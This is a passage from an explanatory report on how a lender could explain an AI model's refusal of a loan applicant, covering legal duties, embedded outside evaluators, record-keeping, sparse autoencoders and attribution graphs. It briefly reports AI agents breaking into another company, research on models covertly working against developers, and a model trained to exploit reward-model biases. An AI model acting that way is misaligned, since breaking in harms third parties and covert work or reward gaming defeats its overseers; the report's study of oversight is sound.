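Article 25(4) may be more useful. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, "technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A lender could cite this when it negotiates with the developer. But the article refers to the provider's obligations, and the Act makes the deployer responsible for explaining a decision. The developer could therefore reply that it owes the lender no help with Ms A.'s letter. This article, too, has been postponed until December 2027.

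### Asking the developer

Even without a clear right to the developer's help, the lender could ask the developer to analyse its refusal of Ms A. The developer has the weights, the software and often its own interpretability team, so it could probably start sooner than anyone else. Such an analysis has no established price, and the cost would recur because each statement of reasons must be about the individual case. A lender that refuses 1,000 people a month might need 1,000 analyses a month.

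The developer would have a serious conflict of interest. If it found that the model had counted maternity leave against Ms A., other lenders' customers might sue over the same model. Neither Ms A. nor the lender could check the analysis by repeating it. A contract could require the developer to keep a record of its analysis and show it to a court-appointed expert, but Casper and colleagues observe that developers have strong incentives to limit outsiders' access unless the law requires them to grant it.

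### Evaluators inside the company

An outside auditor could do the work on the developer's premises. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside its own company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

The programmes that followed require substantial money and staff time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, a total of 24 person-months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week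 project.

Even an ordinary outside evaluation would use up the time the lender has to respond. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations, although outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. Twenty business days is about as long as the GDPR normally gives the lender to answer Ms A., and those evaluations test a model in general rather than explain a single decision.

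The pledges of September 2026 concern safety and do not cover individual decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, for example, that Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. At Anthropic, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have access similar to that of the company's risk assessment teams. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data and model architecture remain off limits. Ms A.'s file would be customer data, so the evaluators could not see it, and they could hardly trace a computation through a model without access to its architecture.

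The work of the interpretability company Goodfire comes closest to what Ms A. needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to have Goodfire's researchers analyse the internals of its models. They will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Still, the arrangement shows that a developer can let outsiders examine a closed frontier model when it wants to.

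The independence of outside evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that OpenAI's assessors have narrow remits and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. An auditor hired to explain loan refusals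 would need clearer rules, since its findings could decide a lawsuit between the developer's customer and a member of the public.

### A model the lender can open

The lender could avoid asking permission by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. It could then read and change activations on its own machines. For some of these models it would not need to train SAEs, because Google has published a collection called Gemma Scope for its Gemma models, and Qwen-Scope provides SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen family.

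The lender would pay for the hardware and for staff who know how to use the tools, and it could start work on the day Ms A. asked for an explanation. It would be investigating itself, so it might be tempted to choose the most flattering interpretation. But Ms A.'s expert could download the same weights and SAEs and repeat the analysis if the lender disclosed the prompt and any further training it had given the model. With a closed model, she would need the developer's cooperation.

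A lender can take this route only before it decides. If it put Ms A.'s file through a Gemma model now, it would learn how Gemma treats the file, but nothing reliable about the frontier model that refused her. Switching to a less capable model may also reduce accuracy, although assessing a loan may not require the best model available. The lender could test this on past applications.

### A controlled research service

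The remaining option is for the developer to run a service that lets approved outsiders study the model. Casper and colleagues describe a research API that runs analyses on the developer's servers and returns the results. In one version, auditors design their tests on a mock model, then submit them to be run on the real one.

Such a service might answer a standard question about Ms A.'s file quickly, but the developer would have to build it first, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the right experience. Casper and colleagues note a security risk, since some results, such as the products of weights and activations, might allow an outsider to reconstruct parts of the model. The service would therefore have to refuse some requests, and the developer could use security as a pretext for refusing embarrassing ones. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling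 disputes over individual requests, and say that designing an API that is both secure and flexible enough is an open research problem.

If that problem were solved, a service of this kind would suit Ms A.'s case best, because it could examine the model that actually refused her without releasing the weights. An independent body could run the service and charge lenders a fee, which would reduce the developer's influence over the findings.

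### The records needed to reconstruct a refusal

All of these routes depend on what the lender has kept. CK won her first judgment in October 2019, and the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025. To give an expert a chance of reconstructing Ms A.'s refusal months or years later, the lender needs to store:

- the exact version of the model, and the service that ran it;
- the full prompt, including the guideline, her file and any instructions that the lender's software added;
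- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, and the seed (the number that starts the random draw) if the API accepts one;
- the complete output, including any reasoning the model wrote before its verdict;
- the date and result of every run, including the approvals, with the rule the lender used to turn the results into a decision.

The law already requires some record-keeping. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months. From December 2027, the AI Act will generally require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither rule requires the developer to keep the model running.

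An expert who has the weights and the complete text can largely reconstruct a run, even though its tokens were sampled at random. The expert feeds the recorded prompt and reasoning back into the model, which recomputes the activations at each position without sampling new tokens. Small rounding differences may remain, but the expert would be studying the run that produced the decision.

If the reasoning is missing, running the model again will almost certainly not recover it. Suppose the model wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before refusing Ms A., and each token had a probability of 0.9. The chance of drawing the same 200 tokens again is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion. A new run might also end in a refusal, but with reasoning about the employment gap instead of the debt. Recording the seed helps only if the service also repeats its arithmetic exactly, which commercial services often do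 not do.

The lender may never have received the model's full reasoning. Charnock and colleagues list this reasoning among the things a developer can choose to show evaluators, and ordinary customers may get only a summary. An expert cannot reconstruct the run from a summary, because the model computed its verdict from the text of the full reasoning.

Developers also retire old models. Once Ms A.'s model has gone from the API, the lender still has a complete record of the input but cannot run it on that model. The replacement has different weights, so its verdict on her file is poor evidence of why the old model refused her. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to keep stable access to superseded models so that others can replicate the auditors' results. A developer may also change a model before retiring it, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save memory (quantisation).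 *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders find such changes hard to verify. With a refusal rate of 62%, a small change could alter the verdict.

The developer could save the activations when the model makes its decision, but they would not replace the weights. For an imagined model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per position in each layer, a file of 2,000 tokens produces two billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. An expert could search them but, without the weights, could not change one and run the model again. To make this possible, the lender would need a contract requiring the developer to keep the old weights, and to run them on request, for as long as Ms A. could still bring a claim.

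## Finding what the model represented: sparse autoencoders

Suppose the developer lets a court-appointed expert run Ms A.'s file through the model that refused her and read every activation. The expert would have a vast set of unlabelled numbers in which many concepts overlap. To separate the concepts, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The expert would hope that the features it returns for Ms A.'s file include recognisable ones, such as "debt above the limit" or "maternity leave".

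### How an SAE produces a list of features

The expert starts with ordinary text, not loan files. The model processes a large collection of it, and the expert stores the activations from one chosen layer. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, put the usual amount at hundreds of millions to billions of tokens. The SAE then learns to take each activation apart and put it back together. For an activation h, it computes

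z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns h into z, a longer list giving the strength of each feature. W_enc is a table of weights and b_enc is a list of constants, both set in training. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so that most features are off at any one position. The second line is the decoder, which uses its own weights W_dec and constants b_dec to compute ĥ, the reconstruction of h. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that in the middle layers of a model, a dictionary typically has four to eight times as many features as the activation has numbers.

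Training looks for the weights that minimise the following loss, averaged over all the stored activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths zᵢ multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives shorter lists and worse reconstructions. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which would reduce the penalty without shortening the list.

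The penalty also makes the SAE understate how strong a feature is. If an activation lies exactly 3 units along one direction and λ is 1, the loss is (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 2.5. Newer designs avoid this. A top-k SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when it falls below that threshold.

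Features start without labels. To label one, an automated pipeline collects the passages that activate it most strongly and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. The label therefore describes the texts that activate the feature, not the feature's effect on the output of the model under study.

The expert can now run Ms A.'s file through the model and the encoder, and look up the label of every feature whose strength is above zero. For a file of 2,000 tokens, an SAE that keeps 100 features per token would return 200,000 entries per layer. The expert would probably concentrate on the last position before the verdict, but would still have to choose among 100 labels in each of several dozen layers.

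### Two accounts of the same activation

Suppose that the activation at this last position has only two numbers, (3, 4), that λ is 1 and that the constants are zero. One SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), labelled "employment gap", and (0, 1), labelled "maternity leave". It returns strengths of 3 and 4, so the reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 7.

Another SAE has the same two directions and a third, (0.6, 0.8), labelled "unstable income". Since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), it can use that feature alone, with a strength of 5. This reconstruction is also exact, but the penalty falls from 7 to 5. The SAE can also combine all three features. If c is the strength of "unstable income", then strengths of 3 − 0.6c for the gap and 4 − 0.8c for the leave give an exact reconstruction for any c from 0 to 5. The penalty is 7 − 0.4c, which is lowest when c is 5 and the other two features are at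 zero.

Ms A. would get very different accounts from these two SAEs. If the expert reports "maternity leave", she has reason to suspect discrimination. If the expert reports "unstable income", the model seems to have considered something that a lender may lawfully consider. Whether the shorter account is right depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If they respond only to its second number, the maternity leave had all the effect, and the label "unstable income" conceals it. If they respond to 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, "unstable income" is a good description. The loss is calculated without the later layers, so the expert cannot tell from a low loss which of these is the case.

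A top-k SAE does not solve the problem. With k = 2, the one-feature and two-feature accounts are equally good, because both reconstruct the activation exactly and no penalty distinguishes them.

Real activations probably allow many such alternatives. Barez and colleagues explain that training reliably recovers the true features, if there are any, only when their directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and that this is unlikely in a large language model. They advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". As a possible remedy, they describe fine-tuning the model together with its SAE while forcing the directions towards right angles, so that each activation has only one description. A lender could ask for such a model before using it to make decisions. Fine-tuning the model afterwards would not help explain Ms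 A.'s refusal, because it would change the weights and the expert would be examining a different model.

### Features that stay silent or divide

The larger dictionary in the example contains a "maternity leave" feature, but its strength on Ms A.'s file is zero. An expert who looked only at that feature would conclude that the model had not represented the leave.

Something similar happens in real SAEs, and researchers call it absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word now includes part of its direction. Training encourages this because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. Experts can look for absorption with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If a probe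 for maternity leave responds strongly to Ms A.'s file but the SAE's maternity leave feature does not, another feature may have absorbed it.

Features also split as dictionaries grow. A small SAE may have one feature for "bank", while a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks. Similarly, a small SAE might show only "employment gap" for Ms A., while a larger one would distinguish gaps for illness, redundancy and childbirth. Whether her maternity leave appears in the expert's report may therefore depend on how large a dictionary the expert could afford to train.

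The reconstruction is also usually inexact, and the remainder has no labels. In a case as close as Ms A.'s, even a small remainder might change the verdict.

### Different seeds, different features

A random seed sets an SAE's starting weights, which training then adjusts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the result depends on that seed. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed, and matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

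For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. The figure was 42% on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. One expert's SAE might therefore have a feature for maternity leave when another expert's does not.

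The result depends on the SAE's design. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of the older kind, had found more than 90% of features shared. An expert who chooses a top-k SAE to get accurate strengths may therefore get a less reproducible list of features.

Later work makes the instability look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though their criterion was looser because it compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly all the other runs or almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable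 ones. The unstable features were more often about the surface of the text, and their labels mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs divided that region differently, as the two dictionaries in the example describe the same plane with different directions. An expert might therefore be fairly confident that the model had represented something to do with gaps, leave and income, but the legal question in Ms A.'s case is which of these it represented.

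Rarity is another reason to doubt that a "maternity leave" feature would be stable. In the GPT-2 experiments, unstable features were active at 0.18% of positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Barez and colleagues likewise report that rare and context-specific features vary most between seeds. Few of the texts used to train an SAE will mention maternity leave, and fewer still will mention it in connection with a loan.

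The expert could not tell from ordinary quality scores whether an SAE's features would change with more training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them. An SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the larger-data SAE. With 50 million activations, the figure rose to 29%.

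An expert could reduce the problem by training several SAEs and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs this way, which reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs after brief further training. A second expert could probably reproduce a list of features from such an SAE. But a feature's absence from the list would be weaker evidence that the model had not represented it, because the first expert might have discarded a "maternity leave" feature that appeared in only a few of the original SAEs.

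### Good labels for an untrained model

A feature can have an accurate label even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. The researchers then showed the language model each label alongside passages with certain words marked, and asked whether the feature was active on those words. A good label should help the language model answer correctly.

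In many settings, the labels for random models scored about as well as those for trained models, particularly for large models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell roughly to chance. One explanation they consider is that a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and the SAE finds that information.

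In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract, whereas in random models they mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that label scores are useful but not sufficient evidence of learned computation.

A feature that is active on the words "maternity leave" in Ms A.'s file may therefore represent only those words, which the lender already knows are in the file. The expert could replace them with "at home with her newborn" and check whether the feature is still active. If it is, the feature more plausibly represents the leave itself.

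### Rewording the file

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied how far rewording can change the whole list of features. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles and chose a word with many meanings in each. They then reworded the text before that word by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, or having a language model rewrite the sentence. They compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after, measuring overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.62 means that the lists share about 15 of their 20 features, and 0.33 means that they share about 10.

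They tested five small open models. These are the results for SAEs, in the layer where each model did worst:

| Model | One synonym | All content words | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

To get these figures, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewordings of a sentence and noted the range that each number in them covered. They then searched within those ranges for the combination of numbers that changed the list most. The figures give the overlap for that combination, not for a real sentence. There may be no real sentence that produces it, so an ordinary rewording could change the list much less. The search may also have missed combinations that change the list more. In one example,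 the chosen word was "culture" in a sentence about culturing a laboratory sample. Four of its eight strongest features had labels related to biology, and the search found a combination that removed all four from the top eight. Transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing an activation, were also fragile.

The same effect may occur with Ms A.'s file, because "leave" also has many meanings. Two lenders might get noticeably different lists for the same applicant if one writes "maternity leave" and the other writes "parental absence".

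Ladner and Althoff caution that the model may compute something different when the wording changes, in which case its features should change too. In their experiments, GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the rewordings with a single synonym. The expert in Ms A.'s case could therefore record the refusal rate along with the features. If the rate stayed at 62% across ten rewordings while "maternity leave" appeared on only four of the ten lists, the feature would be weak evidence of why the model refused her. If the rate rose whenever the feature appeared, the feature would be worth testing by intervention.

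Ladner and Althoff also made an SAE for GPT-2 more robust by retraining it to keep its error small over the whole range of activations that the rewordings produced, not only on the original sentence. The largest error they could not mathematically rule out fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, though the SAE reconstructed the original sentence slightly less accurately. The lists of strongest features remained unstable, however. They could prove for only two or three of the top 20 that no combination of activations within the range would displace them. They think GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording is a reasonable explanation. If it is the cause, better SAEs will not produce a stable list for such a model.

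### Searching for one legal concept

The expert can ask about maternity leave without a complete list. A more direct approach is to write several hundred short loan files, half of which mention maternity leave, and train a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two halves. Barez and colleagues suggest that such supervised methods may be more reliable than SAEs when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

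Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view in March 2025. It reported that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of text, and said it would give SAE research lower priority. Google still released SAEs for its Gemma 3 models later that year, and the more stable and more robust versions described above date from 2026. But Barez and colleagues caution that improving SAEs' scores for sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably make them more useful in practice.

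*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) used both probes and SAE features to test whether the activations of three open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, showed which legal factors a passage contained. The 26 factors are fact patterns that legal experts had drawn from American trade-secret cases, for example that the owner of the information took no security measures. Language models wrote and labelled nearly 8,000 short passages, most of them expressing one of the factors. A human check of 220 sampled passages found 98.6% agreement with the labels.

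Their score is the probability that a classifier ranks a passage with the factor above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on the full activations scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. The single SAE feature chosen for each factor scored between 0.86 and 1.00 at its best layer. In the middle layer of each model, one chosen feature averaged about 0.95, five chosen features averaged nearly 0.99, and five random features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58.

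Legal concepts can therefore be read from these models, often from very few features. This is encouraging for an expert looking for maternity leave. But a classifier that counted only words and pairs of words also did almost perfectly on the same passages, so the features might be detecting vocabulary. Real case files are also longer and messier than the generated passages, which were two to four sentences long.

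Some features did not separate factors that a lawyer would keep apart. In the smallest model, the same feature best predicted both that the secret could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant had reverse-engineered it. A feature in Ms A.'s file might similarly respond to maternity leave, sick leave and a sabbatical. The expert could not then use it to show that the model had singled out a circumstance connected with her sex. Zhang and Ashley did not suppress or amplify any feature, so they do not know whether the models' answers depend on the features they found.

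### Which of the six conditions a feature list meets

A feature list describes Ms A.'s own case, because the feature strengths come from her file, even though the labels come from other people's texts. It does not show that a statement of reasons correctly describes how the model reached its decision, since the model may represent her maternity leave without using it to decide.

For the same reason, the list does not identify the main factors. The expert could rank the features by strength, but strength measures how much of the activation a feature accounts for, not how much it contributed to the refusal. A feature for the layout of the form might be stronger than one for debt yet make no difference to the refusal.

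Ms A. could understand a handful of labels but not 200,000, and whoever shortened the list for her would need to know which features had mattered. If "maternity leave" was on the list, she could use it to demand further tests. That label alone would be a weak basis for contesting the decision, because the lender could commission a second SAE and cite a label from it, such as "unstable income".

Whether the list could be ready within a month depends on who holds the weights and whether an SAE for the model already exists. If an SAE exists, reading off the features takes little longer than running the model on the file. A developer without a suitable SAE would first have to train one and label its features.

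## Tracing how the decision was produced: circuits and attribution graphs

Suppose the expert finds that a "maternity leave" feature is active when the model processes Ms A.'s file. To learn whether it contributed to the refusal, the expert has to follow its effects through the later layers to the word "refuse". Researchers call this circuit analysis. A circuit is a part of the network that leads from the input to a particular output, for example a set of features and the connections between them.

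Much of this research looks for the mechanism behind a whole task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, but Ms A. needs an account of one refusal. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method from Anthropic that analyses one prompt at a time and produces an attribution graph. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

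### A readable substitute for the MLPs

An SAE takes an activation apart but does not show what the model does with it next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a transcoder, which learns to imitate an MLP: it receives what the MLP receives and tries to produce the same output from a few active features. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At layer ℓ it computes

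a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

The first line turns the activation x into feature strengths a. The second adds up the contributions of these features and of those in earlier layers. The sum ŷ should match y, the output of the original MLP. As with an SAE, training penalises both reconstruction errors and large numbers of active features.

Researchers can now swap the MLPs for the transcoder to create a replacement model. On an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. A replacement that disagrees this often might not even refuse Ms A.

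Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by correcting the replacement model separately for each prompt. If one entry in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the features add up to only 4.2, an error node supplies the missing 0.8. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the features explain the output, because the error nodes add whatever the features miss. An error node has no label and no incoming connections, so the expert cannot trace it back to anything in the file.

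The transcoder does not replace attention. The method records how strongly each position attended to every other position when the original model processed the prompt, and keeps these patterns fixed. A graph of Ms A.'s refusal could therefore show that the 40% from the guideline reached the position where her repayments appear, but not why the model moved it there.

### From millions of connections to a diagram

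Once attention is fixed, a feature's direct effect on another feature or on the output is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of the source feature and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the target. A debt feature with a strength of 2 and a connection weight of 0.7 to "refuse" contributes 1.4. The contributions to a feature add up to its strength before the threshold is applied.

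Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. The researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that error nodes and pruned nodes had no influence. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough for Ms A.'s lawyer to read in an afternoon would therefore leave out a good deal.

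The researchers then group related features by hand. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers treated them as one because only the initial D mattered. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. In Ms A.'s case, the grouping could determine what the lender tells her. If the graph contained features for "career break", "newborn at home" and "no recent payslips", one expert might group them as "employment gap" and another as "maternity".

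Because the graph describes the replacement model, the last step is to test it on the original. The researchers suppress a group of features, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They regard changes in the output as the best evidence, since some of the agreement between features follows automatically from how they intervene. If the refusal rate fell when the expert did this to "maternity leave", the leave would have played a part. But the size of the fall would not show how Ms A. would have fared without the leave, because pushing a feature below zero is a stronger change than removing it.

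### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to finish a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", led to features that promote the word "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

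They also changed the intermediate step. They took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed Texas and activated California in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model's representation of the state affected its answer. A comparable experiment would be very useful to Ms A. An expert could replace "maternity leave" with "sabbatical" inside the model and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

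However, the graph also contained direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route. The sentence "It worked out the state and then the capital" is true but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes in almost every prompt they studied. A lender that traced one route from Ms A.'s debt through "above the limit" to "refuse" would have to keep looking, because another might lead from her maternity leave to "refuse".

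### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They treat each graph as a set of hypotheses about the original model. If the same success rate held for loan files, which nobody has shown, a lender with 1,000 refusals would get a useful graph for about 250 of them.

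Attention causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)" and to the letter itself, but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The important step happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. They report that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless". Ms A.'s file may well be such a case, since the model has to choose between two set answers by comparing figures from different parts of a long text.

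Prompts unlike the transcoder's training data cause other failures. The researchers disguised a request for malware with jumbled letters. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the model's refusal. A loan file full of abbreviations and table fragments might have the same effect, though a developer could reduce the problem by training the transcoder on loan files.

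The graph also omits inactive features by default. Suppose the model normally activates an "acceptable applicant" feature, but the employment gap in Ms A.'s file suppressed it to zero. The feature would be missing from the graph, even though its suppression led to the refusal. To find it, the expert could compare her file with a similar one that the model approves and look for features active in only one of them.

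Finally, the replacement model may reach the same result as the original in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original and to the corrected replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. A graph's predictions are therefore more reliable for neighbouring features than for features many layers later.

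These gaps limit what a lender could infer from a graph without a "maternity leave" node. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a problem in a safety audit would be only modest evidence that there was none, because the method could easily have missed it. For the same reason, the absence of that node would be only modest evidence that the lender's decision was not discriminatory.

### An invented graph for "refuse"

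Suppose that the method works on Ms A.'s file and that the model gives its verdict in the first word. The contributions to the score for "refuse" add up to 4.0:

| Source | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 1.4 | 35% |
| Employment gap | 0.6 | 15% |
| Error nodes | 1.0 | 25% |
| Small features removed by pruning | 1.0 | 25% |

The two named factors account for half of the total. The lender could truthfully write: "A partial analysis traced half of the model's score for refusal to two factors, your debt ratio and your employment gap. Your debt ratio contributed more." It could not write that her debt was the main reason. The expert could restore the pruned features and read their labels, but the error nodes would remain. If 0.9 of the error nodes' 1.0 came from the employment gap, the gap would contribute 1.5 in total, more than the debt ratio.

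Even a complete table could mislead her, because the verdict depends on the difference between two scores. At a refusal rate of 62%, "refuse" is 0.49 ahead of "approve". If the employment gap adds 0.6 to "refuse" and nothing to "approve", removing it and changing nothing else would put "refuse" 0.11 behind and lower the refusal rate to 47%. The debt ratio might add 1.4 to "refuse" but also 1.2 to "approve", because figures of this kind make any verdict on a loan more likely. Removing it would then lower the refusal rate only to 57%. The employment gap would have had the larger effect on the decision, despite its smaller share in the table.

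Lindsey and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They find that many features do routine work of this kind. In arithmetic prompts, for example, many simply make the model more likely to output a number. The expert should therefore trace the difference between the scores for "refuse" and "approve", not just the score for "refuse".

The 1.4 also depends on the comparison chosen. It is measured against a debt feature that is switched off entirely, whereas Ms A. wants to know what effect the 50 euros above the limit had. If the same feature contributed 1.3 for an applicant at exactly 40%, the excess accounted for only 0.1. The American commentary on scoring systems suits her question better because it compares the applicant with those who only just passed. An expert could make a similar comparison by drawing a second graph for a file at the limit and subtracting the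 feature's contribution there from the 1.4.

An intervention may also contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned that reward models (programs that score answers during training) give higher scores to certain things, such as chocolate in recipes. Researchers had trained the model to favour those things for that reason. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The route through the features for reward-model biases was quite weak in the graph, but when the team suppressed those features, the answer changed to "vegetables". Before describing the employment gap as a minor factor, the lender would need to suppress the corresponding features and measure the refusal rate again.

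### A verdict after thousands of words

An attribution graph explains one token. That is enough if the model immediately answers "refuse", but many current models first write out long reasoning. Suppose the model in Ms A.'s case writes 2,000 words and ends with "The application should therefore be refused. Verdict: refuse." A graph for the last word would probably show that the model repeated what it had just written.

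Ameisen and colleagues describe a simple version of this problem. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after "Aunt". The graph traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but not very informative. In Ms A.'s case, the expert would have to go back to the sentence that first recommended refusal, then to the sentences that led to it, and draw a new graph at each step.

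Lindsey and colleagues estimate that when the method works, a trained person needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture for one token, and more time to validate it. If 2,000 words are about 3,000 tokens, tracing them all would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours before validation. The expert could concentrate on the few words where the reasoning changed direction, but would first have to identify them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the method needs to improve before it can handle reasoning of this length, and suggests that AI could help interpret the results.

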